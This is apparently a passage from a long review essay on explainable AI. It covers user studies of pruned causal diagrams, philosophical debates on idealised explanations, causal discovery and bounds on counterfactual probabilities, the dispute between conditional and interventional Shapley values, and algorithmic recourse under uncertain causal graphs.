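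The highlighting experiments help explain why. People who saw the full diagram with the relevant arrows in orange did better than people who saw it without the colour, though both groups had just as much to reconcile with their own beliefs. This suggests that the hard part is knowing where to look. Adding only two variables and two arrows to the small diagrams lowered accuracy from 74.6 to 63.3 per cent, even though the researchers expected the additions to help people rule out a wrong answer.

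In the last experiment, participants chose before each question how much information they wanted. They asked for the small diagram 42 per cent of the time and the full one 14 per cent of the time. Those who asked for the full diagram, or for none, did worse than those who asked for the small one. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people may ask for more information on topics they find hard. The drop in accuracy with "a little extra" also shrank to about three points and was no longer significant. People were most confident, on average, when they wanted no diagram, and higher confidence was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

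### Where simplicity did not help

One question about weight is missing from the table. Its small diagram showed food advertisements affecting diet and diet affecting weight. The options included adding vegetables to recipes and skipping television commercials. Without a diagram, 96 per cent of people chose the vegetables, compared with 85 per cent with the full diagram. With the small diagram, only 55 per cent chose them, because 44 per cent wanted to skip the commercials instead.

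Kleinberg and Marsh left this question out of their accuracy figures because they think neither answer is strictly correct. But they also point out that, in a chain of uncertain links, acting on the nearest cause is more likely to work. If we count vegetables as the correct answer and average over all four weight questions, the scores are about 77 per cent with small diagrams, 75 with none and 72 with the full one, so small diagrams lose most of their advantage over having no diagram.

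In another exception, highlighting didn't significantly help with questions about an imaginary dance contest between aliens, although small diagrams had. People with graduate education also gained little from the small diagrams they chose, scoring 65 per cent with them and 61 per cent without a diagram, while other participants scored 78 or 79 per cent with them. The researchers suggest that highly educated people may distrust a diagram that seems to leave things out.

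The chain question illustrates a more general difficulty, which is that whoever prunes a causal model needs to know which part of it answers the question. Kleinberg and Marsh knew the best answer before they drew each small diagram, and for the other questions they drew only the causes that led to it, so a small diagram is partly a hint. They acknowledge that their diagrams steer people towards the target, and they see this as useful for public health agencies and others who give advice. But a diagram can steer people just as well towards a poor choice, as the one about advertisements arguably did.

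### From everyday decisions to classifiers

Participants in these experiments advised imaginary people about food or money, and were not asked to consider why a machine learning program had made a decision. Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change, which resembles the decisions in the experiments. But a developer looking for unexpected behaviour can't say in advance which arrows in a causal diagram are relevant, so a diagram simplified to answer one question might hide the fault.

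The StarCraft II experiment is more directly relevant and also gives weak support for simpler explanations. Only the explanations from the basic graph were clearly better than no explanation.

The small diagrams were also causal diagrams, which Kleinberg and Marsh cut from larger ones based on the government map and published guidance. No group received a list of feature weights or a rule instead of a causal diagram. The results therefore support showing people less of an expert's model, but not discarding it. Someone still has to build the large diagram, or at least know enough of it to choose the right piece.

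Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested shortened explanations of conclusions drawn by Consensus, a system that reasons by explicit logical rules. Consensus can infer, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. It records every step, including many that no human would bother to state. The researchers wrote a program to shorten these records. It could drop trivial logical steps, omit the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, or leave out background facts such as the location of a port.

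After exclusions, the study included 111 members of the public. Each compared six pairs of explanations, with a shorter and a longer one side by side, and rated both for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. They generally preferred the longer version, which was rated significantly higher on all five scales in 10 of 18 comparisons.

Longer explanations were not always better, however. Restoring the trivial logical steps made no significant difference, and many participants found the result repetitive. Restoring background facts, such as that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 in an explanation of a heatwave prediction, didn't help either when the general rules were already there. The general rules were more useful. One participant found an explanation of a fog forecast disjointed without them, since nothing connected the weather conditions to the fog. Five people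 with a defence background gave similar answers. One of them needed the system's definition of illegal fishing, which doesn't depend on there being any fish.

Blom and colleagues conclude that people care about coherence, meaning how well the causes in an explanation fit together, and about which kinds of information it contains. They didn't measure coherence directly but inferred its importance from participants' comments and from the ratings of explanations with and without the general rules. Longer explanations also have a natural advantage on two of the five scales, completeness and detail. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings record what people liked, not whether the explanations helped them decide anything.

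That difference in measurement explains part of the apparent conflict with Kleinberg and Marsh, whose participants made better decisions with less information. The material also differed. Everything in the longer explanations had contributed to the conclusion people were asking about, while the extra arrows in the full diagrams mostly concerned other decisions. Both sets of results fit a modest case for pruning, in which an explanation leaves out causes that don't bear on the question but keeps the links that make sense of the remaining ones. For example, an explanation of the grey-hair classifier could omit make-up, but should keep the arrow from age to hair if the question was about age.

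### Explanations without a causal model of the world

The more radical proposal drops that arrow too. The best argument for it is that people can check the result. Anyone who can run the classifier can test the grey-hair rule on as many photographs as they like, but nobody can test an expert's claim about whether a particular young man would have smiled if he were old. If the person asking only wants to know how the classifier treats faces, facts about ageing aren't part of the answer, and mistakes about ageing can only make it worse.

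A rule also covers many cases at once. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a philosophical critique of the field, Páez favours simple surrogates for the whole model, such as short lists of if-then rules or small decision trees, in which a few questions lead to a verdict. A person can follow a tree's other branches to see which answers would have led to a different verdict. This is a kind of what-if reasoning, but it doesn't show whether one answer would have changed along with another.

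Páez cites several user studies in support. In one, by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw rules became better at identifying the factor that had decided a system's advice, unlike people who saw only counterfactuals. Neither group became better at predicting the advice in new situations. In an older study, Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that decision rules gave people better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations. These results are modest. As Páez describes them, the studies compare rules with counterfactuals or with no explanation, so they don't show that a rule does better than a pruned causal diagram.

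One of his examples is a list of if-then rules for predicting strokes. It is about as complicated as the scoring charts that doctors already use, and roughly as accurate as some much more complex methods. But the list makes the predictions itself instead of explaining another model's. Its accuracy is a reason to consider replacing a complex classifier with short rules, though it doesn't show that short rules can explain that classifier.

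### Models that are false but useful

For most real classifiers, an explanation in the form of a short rule or a weighted sum will be partly wrong. An explanation model such as LIME's reaches its answers differently from the model it explains, and sometimes reaches different answers. Critics therefore argue that it rationalizes decisions after the fact without genuinely explaining them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection.

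Fleisher replies that scientists also learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another, and it still helps us understand why a heated gas pushes harder on its container. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. If LIME and similar methods produce idealised models of a classifier, those models can give people real understanding of it without matching it perfectly or computing results the same way.

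Defending simple explanations as idealisations is a good answer to anyone who demands that an explanation be perfectly true, but it is less help to people who want to leave causes out. According to Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Fleisher thinks a person understands why something happened when she grasps information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. On this view, LIME is explanatory because it represents causal patterns inside the network. Its weights are still causal claims, though about the classifier and not the world. The defence works equally well for an expert's causal model, which is also an idealisation because it reduces ageing to a few concepts.

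Páez draws a different conclusion from the same falsehoods. Philosophers usually require a scientific explanation to be factive, which means everything in it must be true. A surrogate for a whole classifier does not meet this requirement. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that if an explanation completely matched the original model, nobody would need the original.

Páez thinks that explanations of single verdicts are no more successful. On the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A trained network contains no general laws, only weights, which are numbers fitted to one collection of data. Even a complete list of the weights wouldn't show how they relate to features that people recognise. Páez adds that nobody can verify which weights the network uses, because many different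 sets would perform about equally well. That seems mistaken. The training data don't single out one set, but the developers have the trained network and can read its weights. They therefore have a true description of the network, though it doesn't help anyone understand the verdict.

Páez proposes aiming for understanding, which he treats as a skill, instead of explanations. A person understands a classifier if she can use what she has learned about it, for instance to work out what would change its decision, to repair it or to game it. Researchers can test for this skill. A surrogate model only has to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and he adds that it should be "causal enough". Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, but elsewhere a decision tree with very few variables may be enough, even if it contains some spurious correlations.

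Páez therefore only partly supports those who would leave causes out of explanations. He criticises methods that explain one decision at a time, such as LIME and SHAP, because they identify the features that mattered without showing how those features depend on one another. He turns to simpler models partly because a full causal model is so hard to specify. If an expert could supply a small causal model that people understood, Páez's argument would give no reason to reject it.

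Success is also a risky standard if we define it loosely. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights only reveal whether the classifier is right. Its users make better decisions but learn nothing true about how the classifier works. Páez could answer that these users couldn't say what would change the classifier's verdict. The test would then have to include questions of that kind as well as measure users' decisions.

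Knoks and Raleigh accept that a simplified model can give some understanding of a neural network, but they see a difference from simplified models in science. A physicist knows what the ideal gas law leaves out, and so has a good idea of when it will fail. Nobody knows nearly as well what a simplified model of a network leaves out. Running the network and the simplified model on the same cases reveals some of their disagreements, but not the reasons for them or what will happen with unusual inputs. A simplification can also mislead even when its makers chose it knowingly. *SIDEs* (2024), which examines when such distortions become deceptive, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computation but shifted too much of the blame from roads to farms, and the modellers later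 removed it.

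## The case for more flexible models

An explanation model can avoid relying on an expert's account of causes by leaving causes out, or by including them without claiming to know exactly how they work. The argument for the second approach is that every assumption an expert adds may be wrong, and often no one can detect the mistake from the data. An explanation model should therefore assume as little as the data allow, and its makers should show people what remains unknown.

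A single number hides this kind of doubt. If the young woman in the toy population is told "1/3", she can't tell that the figure depends on ruling out people who are grey only in youth. A range of 1/3 to 4/9 would at least show her that the figure is uncertain, and by how much.

The makers of an expert-specified causal model could leave either its graph or its functions unspecified. Some researchers learn the graph from data instead of asking an expert to draw it. Others accept the expert's graph, leave the functions unspecified and report an interval.

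### Learning the graph from data

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose training a classifier in the usual way, recording its predictions, and then running a causal discovery algorithm called FCI on those predictions and a set of labelled features, such as the shape of a bird's wing. The only causal knowledge they supply is that a prediction can't influence what is in the picture. They use the resulting graph to identify which features are causes of the prediction.

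FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or with some of the others held fixed. The pattern of remaining links then determines the direction of some arrows. The method would miss two influences that cancel exactly, because it treats variables that look independent as having no causal link. But it doesn't assume the list of features is complete, which matters because nobody can list everything a neural network might respond to.

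| Link in the learned graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → verdict | The feature is a cause of the verdict |
| Feature ↔ verdict | Something not on the list influences both, and the feature is not a cause |
| Feature o→ verdict | The feature may be a cause, or something not on the list may influence both, or both |
| None | The two are independent once certain other features are fixed |

Sani and colleagues first tried this on artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. A simulated person responded to some of the images, and only vertical bars and circles made a response more likely. But circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the response without causing it. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 images, and it predicted the response with 81 per cent accuracy. They then left circles off the list of features. In the learned graph, vertical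 bars were a possible cause of the network's prediction, and rectangles were connected to it only through an unlisted common cause. An analyst who saw this graph would know that the list was missing something important.

This was possible because horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely. If rectangles influenced the verdict, horizontal bars should be associated with the verdict too, even among images with the same vertical bars. If there is no such association, something else must link rectangles to the verdict.

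The result is encouraging, but although the researchers knew what caused the simulated person's responses, they did not know for certain what the network used. The network could have learned to use rectangles as a shortcut. Adding a rectangle to an image and running the network again would test this directly.

They then explained two classifiers trained on real images. One sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87 per cent accuracy, and the other detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75 per cent accuracy. Because small changes in the data can change a learned graph, they repeated the search on 50 random resamples of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data. The most stable causes of the bird classifications were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For the pneumonia classifier, the most stable causes were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and cloudy patches in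 the lungs, all findings from radiologists' reports.

LIME and SHAP, applied to the same classifiers, highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lung. A highlighted wing could mean that its shape or its pattern mattered, because both occupy the same pixels, whereas the learned graph can separate the two.

These results are weaker than they may sound. The stability measure counted links marked "possible cause" along with definite ones. The researchers call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. The X-ray experiment used only 239 images, and radiologists had reported no findings at all in its healthy comparison images. Any common finding would therefore have been associated with pneumonia in the data, whether or not the network used it.

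Sani and colleagues point out that with so little background knowledge, the data may fail to rule out hidden common causes anywhere, and the graph then supports only negative conclusions. People also still have to choose the features, because none of the several automatic methods the researchers considered produced features that a person could reliably recognise and name. The graph describes the classifier's behaviour in general, so it can't be used to answer the young woman's question about her own photograph. However, an auditor needs only the classifier's verdicts, which helps when a company keeps the classifier secret.

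Other discovery methods always return a complete graph, with every arrow decided. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes tests of one such method, by Kalainathan and colleagues. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It found other true arrows between 4 and 92 times, and it included one false arrow 95 times. Buijsman reports that it still did better than many methods that don't use neural networks. A complete graph learned this way may therefore contain as many doubtful arrows as an expert's, without anyone having vouched for them.

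### Extracting equations from the explained model

Researchers who can look inside the model being explained can also extract structural equations from it. They propose a small structural model of how the network might do a task, and link each of its variables to some part of the network. They then change a variable in the small model, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way.

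Buijsman reports that Wu and colleagues compared structural models with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price fell between two limits. Structural models with at most two intermediate variables matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85 per cent of test cases, and they still worked well when the researchers changed the limits.

Buijsman asks whether such equations could explain the world the network makes predictions about, and he expects them to contain errors. His main example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Equations extracted from this model would imply that asthma protects people against dying of pneumonia. Adding the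 level of care as an input might help, but the network would still not represent how its inputs influence one another.

Buijsman also expects some extracted equations to break physical laws. Kawamleh discusses a network for predicting climate change that violates the conservation of energy, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Equations extracted from that network would violate the law too. Buijsman concludes that extracted equations are candidates for scientists to test and refine by experiment, and that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

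The asthma equation would still correctly describe the risk model, which gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. A developer could learn from it that the model was unsafe for deciding who needs care, but a patient who took it as a fact about asthma would be badly misled.

### Leaving the functions open

The second way to make the model more flexible is to keep the causal graph without assuming that the functions are known. Suppose a bank offers its customers a free budgeting course and decides by lottery who can take it. Let X be 1 for people who took the course and Y be 1 for people with at least three months' savings. Because of the lottery, nothing else distorts the comparison between people who took the course and people who didn't. The classifier approves a loan exactly when Y is 1. A man who didn't get a place and has no savings is refused a loan, and he asks whether he would have been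 approved if he had taken the course.

Suppose half of the people who took the course have savings, and so do half of those who didn't. The course may make no difference to anyone, in which case half the customers would save with or without it and the other half wouldn't save either way. This man has no savings, so he must be in the second half, and the probability of sufficiency is 0. The course could also change everyone's behaviour. Half the customers would then save only if they took it, and the other half only if they didn't, perhaps because it persuades them to invest the money. This man neither took the course nor saved, so he must be one of those who would save only with it, and the probability is 1.

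In the first case, the bank would tell him that the course would certainly have made no difference, and in the second that it would certainly have got him the loan. The data are identical in both cases, as in Ibeling and Icard's coin example, so a larger lottery wouldn't help tell them apart. The disagreement doesn't come from the classifier either, whose rule is simple and fully known.

To find the whole range of possible answers, let p<sub>1</sub> be the proportion with savings among people who took the course and p<sub>0</sub> the proportion among those who didn't. Let r be the unknown share of customers who would save only without the course. People who would save either way count equally in p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub>, so the difference p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> is the share who would save only with the course, minus r. The share the man hopes to belong to is therefore p<sub>1</sub>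 − p<sub>0</sub> + r. We already know that he is among the 1 − p<sub>0</sub> who have no savings without the course, which gives

probability of sufficiency = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> + r) / (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)

The only unknown is r. It can't be negative, and it can't be less than p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>, or the share who would save only with the course would be negative. It also can't be more than p<sub>0</sub>, the share who save without the course, or more than 1 − p<sub>1</sub>, the share who don't save with it. Putting these limits into the formula gives the bounds:

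max(0, (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(1, p<sub>1</sub> / (1 − p<sub>0</sub>))

When both proportions are 0.5, the interval runs from 0 to 1. If instead 60 per cent of people have savings with the course and 40 per cent have savings without it, the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 1/3, and the upper bound is 0.6/(1 − 0.4), or 1. If an expert can assure us that the course never stops anyone from saving, which is the monotonicity assumption again, then r is 0 and the answer is exactly 1/3. With r = 0, the formula is the one that Tian and Pearl prove.

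The table shows the populations at the ends of both intervals.

| Customers who would save | 50% and 50%, lowest | 50% and 50%, highest | 60% and 40%, lowest | 60% and 40%, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither case | 50% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Only with the course | 0% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Only without the course | 0% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| In both cases | 50% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

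Bjøru and colleagues use a similar approach to compute such intervals for larger models. They allow every possible response pattern for every variable, keep all the combinations that fit the data, and report the lowest and highest answers. A yes-or-no variable with three causes has 256 possible patterns, and one with four has 65,536, so exact intervals are practical only for fairly simple models. For more complex models, the thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* presents a method that approximates the intervals more accurately and with less computation than earlier methods.

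### How much an explainee learns from an interval

One objection is that a wide interval hardly explains a decision. From "between 0 and 1", the man refused a loan would learn only that the bank doesn't know the answer in his case.

Whether an interval is too wide depends on how it will be used. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the makers of an explanation could set a minimum probability and leave out any statement whose probability falls below it. The remaining statements could then omit their probabilities, which would make them easier to understand. If the minimum were 0.3, the interval from 1/3 to 1 would be narrow enough to justify telling the man that the course might well have got him the loan. If the minimum were 0.8, the interval wouldn't settle whether to mention the course.

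Flexible models also tend to help least with unusual people, for whom explanations may matter most, because the formula tends to give them the widest intervals. If 10 per cent of customers have savings, with or without the course, then r is at most 0.1. A customer without savings is typical, and the probability for him lies between 0 and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If 90 per cent have savings in both groups, r is again at most 0.1, but a customer without savings is now in a minority of 10 per cent, so the denominator is only 0.1 and the interval runs from 0 to 1. The young man who wasn't smiling in the photograph collection was in the same position.

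A more serious problem is that an interval can be too narrow. Bjøru and colleagues say that the interval from the most general model is guaranteed to contain the true probability, but this holds only if the graph is right. Suppose the bank had let customers choose whether to take the course, and the people who signed up were already more careful with money. We then couldn't tell from the 60 and 40 per cent how the course would have affected a man who didn't take it. Any answer from 0 to 1 would fit the data, so the lower bound of 1/3 depended on the lottery as well as the figures. An explainee may think the interval covers everything that could be wrong, but it covers only the choice of functions.

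### When a flexible model fits anything

Flexibility can also make it too easy for an explanation model to pass a test of faithfulness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy it can become for methods like the one applied to Alpaca. Those methods need a mapping between the variables of a small algorithm and the internal states of a network. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, so in effect they look for each variable along particular directions in the network's activations. The formal definition of a match between network and algorithm doesn't require linearity, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction.

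They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Two different inputs never produce the same internal state in any layer.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
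- The network solves the task.

The rough reason is that every layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can use that information to supply whatever value the algorithm needs, so the mapping performs the computation attributed to the network.

They also dropped the last condition in their experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The networks were language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible mappings, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect only for a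 fully trained model that could do the task.

The researchers call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear mapping may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, but once we allow more complicated mappings, we have no principled way to limit their complexity. They add that the theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In another of their tasks, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy under every mapping they tried, apparently because even the flexible mapping was too small.

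This is strong evidence against choosing a flexible explanation model for its good fit. It is weaker evidence against reporting an interval, which shows how much the well-fitting models disagree instead of relying on one of them. The drawback is that an interval as wide as "between 0 and 1" can never be wrong, so its faithfulness is uninformative.

We need a way to measure how much an explanation claims as well as how accurate it is. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) provide one for neural networks in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and then asked how it did so. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two. They also included a trivial causal model that computes the whole sum in one step, which fitted every layer perfectly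 but didn't explain how GPT-2 reached the sum.

None of the other models fitted the middle layers well, so Pîslar and colleagues let different models explain different inputs. They measured faithfulness by copying part of the network's internal state from one input to another and counting how often the output changed as the model predicted. A program assigned each model as many inputs as it could while keeping a chosen level of faithfulness, and left the rest to the trivial model. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

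The combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the researchers required high faithfulness. In a second task, with 64 short logic problems, single models covered at most half the inputs at perfect faithfulness, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When the researchers accepted 80 per cent faithfulness, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

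Flexibility therefore produced a real gain here, but partly by sorting the inputs after seeing which model suited each one. The program didn't have to find a rule for when the network uses each method. Someone given the combined explanation would know that the network uses several methods, but might not be able to predict which one it would use on a new problem.

### Asking the expert for less

An expert who can't specify every function can still narrow the interval by ruling out some response patterns, and a rough limit on one pattern can be nearly as useful as ruling it out. Suppose an expert on household finance thinks the course might stop some customers from saving, but is confident that it does so for at most 10 per cent. If 60 per cent save with the course and 40 per cent without it, the upper bound falls from 1 to (0.2 + 0.1)/0.6, or 1/2, while the lower bound stays at 1/3. If 50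 per cent save in both groups, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.2, and the lower bound stays at 0. If the course actually stops 5 per cent of customers from saving, both narrower intervals still contain the right answer, but an expert who insisted on zero would have given a wrong one.

The bank could also tell the man both that the probability is between 1/3 and 1, and that it is at most 1/2 if the expert is right about how rarely the course backfires. He could then see what the expert contributed and ask someone else about it.

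Partial knowledge can help in the same way when researchers learn the graph from data. Sani and colleagues note that an expert might know that some features come before others, or that certain features can't cause one another. Either fact would rule out some possible graphs and might help researchers determine arrows that they couldn't infer from the data alone.

The expert has to know much more to help with unusual cases. When the saving rate is 90 per cent both with and without the course, the data already imply that the course stops at most 10 per cent of customers from saving, so the expert adds nothing by specifying that limit. To lower the upper bound from 1 to 0.1, the expert would need to know that the course stops at most 1 in 100 customers from saving.

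## Is the explanation about the model or about the world?

Suppose a lender's program gives each applicant a score equal to her savings, x<sub>1</sub>. The application form also records her result on a test of financial knowledge, x<sub>2</sub>, but the program doesn't use it. We measure both in points above or below the average. Suppose also that knowing more about money makes people save more, so x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> + noise, where the noise is everything else that affects savings and is unrelated to knowledge. One applicant has 4 points of knowledge and 6 points of savings, so her score is 6. Does her knowledge matter to her score?

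The program never reads the test result, so an auditor can change it on the form from 4 to 0 and the score will still be 6. But if the applicant had really known no more about money than the average person, she would have had 4 points less in savings and a score of 2. Each point of knowledge therefore raises the score by a point. A forecaster who knows her test result but not her savings would predict a score of 4, because people with her knowledge have 4 points of savings on average.

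| Who is asking | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor checking the code | Only the entry on the form | The score stays at 6 |
| An adviser helping the applicant | Her knowledge, and her savings with it | The score would have been 2 |
| A forecaster predicting decisions | Nothing | The expected score is 4 |

All three answers are correct. The auditor needs only the program, and the forecaster needs only past records. The adviser also has to know why knowledge and savings go together. Perhaps people with savings take more interest in money and so learn more about it. If both variables follow bell curves, that world can produce exactly the same records as the first one. The auditor and the forecaster would give the same answers as before, but a course in personal finance would no longer improve the applicant's score. An expert who knows which variable influences the other therefore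 matters only to the adviser.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have argued over a version of this example for years, sometimes without noticing that they were asking different questions. SHAP scores features with Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate them, an analyst has to decide what output to expect when only some of the features are known. In the conditional version, she fills in the missing features from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones, while in the interventional version she draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known ones.

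The applicant's score is 6 points above the average. In the conditional version, revealing her test result raises the expected score from 0 to 4, and then revealing her savings raises it to 6. If we reveal her savings first, the expected score rises to 6 and the test result adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 points of credit to the test result and 4 to savings. In the interventional version, the test result never changes the expected score, so it gets 0 and savings get 6.

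Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. In their example, two inputs always agree and the program returns the first, but the conditional version gives half the credit to the second. They distinguish a person's true features from the values someone enters into the program. An intervention changes only the entered values, so the only causal knowledge it requires is that a program's inputs determine its output. Lundberg and Lee had based SHAP on conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that researchers who tried to improve it were making SHAP worse.

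Their numerical tests add less than their argument does. They used linear functions, took the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, and found that interventional values came closer to this product. But for a linear function, the product is the interventional value, so they assumed the answer to the question in dispute.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

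They present this as useful to applicants who want to know what to change. However, the experiment changed some entries in a table and kept the rest fixed, whereas an applicant who closes some bank accounts or asks for a smaller loan may alter other features as well. The result shows which ranking finds the inputs the model responds to, which is what an auditor needs to know.

For the opposite case, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional values did, because they also assign importance to genes the model dropped. A biologist deciding what to test next would prefer that ranking. But interventional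 values did about as well once the researchers switched to a model that keeps correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. The biologist would still have to do the tests, because neither ranking can distinguish a gene that affects the response from one that is only correlated with it.

Conditional values can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a variable that is not one of its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values assigned some of the credit to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with the inputs. A regulator might use conditional values to find out whether a lender's model relies on stand-ins for an attribute the lender has left out, although the researchers admit that a simple check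 of correlations would also work.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that researchers disagree about whether such credit is a merit or a paradox, and finds serious faults in both versions. The conditional version requires another model of how the features relate to one another. The interventional version runs the program on combinations of values that it was never trained on and that may never occur, such as a tall adult who weighs as much as a toddler. The results show how the program behaves on such inputs, but that may not matter to anyone whose data could never look like that.

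Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that treats every missing feature as independent of the others, which produces even more impossible combinations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that changing versions doesn't help when two correlated features have nearly equal effects. When the coefficients differed by 0.10, the ranking of such a pair flipped at a rate of 0.479 in one version and 0.337 in the other. The paper calls these versions "marginal" and "interventional", two words that Janzing and colleagues use for the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it uses, but because the names vary, it would be safer to state the question the numbers are used to answer.

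The applicant can't learn from any of these numbers that she would have scored 4 points lower with average knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes calculating credit as if the applicant's actual features were changed, not only the entries on her form. Her knowledge would then get 2 points of credit if knowledge raises savings, and none if savings raise knowledge.

### Internal and external causes

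The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* draws a similar distinction between internally and externally causal methods. Interventional Shapley values are internal, because they measure the direct effect of inputs on the model's output. The framework of Bjøru and colleagues is external, because it starts with real-world concepts such as age. Conditional Shapley values are neither, because they reflect associations.

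According to the thesis, the two categories also describe the output in different terms. Internal methods use the classifier's own inputs, which works well for a loan form and badly for a photograph. But an auditor can use the terms of an external method without its causal model, as Bjøru and colleagues' test of grey hair showed.

### Advice on reversing a decision

A person who has been refused a loan often wants to know what to do about it. Researchers call this algorithmic recourse, and it depends on the causal structure of the world. The usual counterfactual explanation assumes the person can change each input separately, and it doesn't specify which action would bring about the change it describes. It would never include studying as a step for our applicant, because the program doesn't use her test result, even if studying were the easiest way for her to increase her savings.

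Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that if the advised action affects other features, then in general nobody can guarantee that it will reverse the decision without knowing the true structural equations. This holds for any amount and any kind of data.

The proof, like the coin example from Ibeling and Icard, uses two sets of equations that no experiment can distinguish. Both describe three features and contain a hidden number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to some maximum, say 100. Under certain conditions, the third feature equals the hidden number in the first set and 100 minus the hidden number in the second. Now take a person whose features are 1, 0 and 0. These values imply that her hidden number is 0. If she had changed the first feature to 0, her features would have been 0, 0 and 0 under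 the first set, and 0, 0 and 100 under the second. If the lender approves anyone whose third feature is above 50, advice to change the first feature to 0 would get her approved under the second set but not under the first.

Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that is probably right. One is to assume that the background factors add bell-shaped noise, and average over the many equations that fit the data. The other is to make no assumption about the equations and estimate the action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, both gave more reliable advice than a single fitted set of equations. Both need an expert, or someone else, to supply the causal graph.

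*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. In its example, the data can't show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce her debt or her debt prevents her from saving. The easiest action under each causal graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which changes both savings and debt, works under both.

Sometimes no action works in every candidate graph. In one simulation with 20 variables, the researchers compared a strict rule that required an action to work in every graph with a looser rule that allowed it to fail in some.

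| Rule | People offered an action, out of 1,000 | Actions that really worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must work in every graph | 341 | 251 | 74% |
| May fail in some graphs | 436 | 184 | 42% |

Under the looser rule, 95 more people received advice, but 67 fewer got the decision they wanted, presumably because the rule allowed less demanding actions, which failed more often under the true graph. An expert who could rule out some of the graphs would help, since an action would have fewer conditions to meet. Agreement among the graphs did not guarantee success, as about a quarter of the actions failed even under the strict rule.

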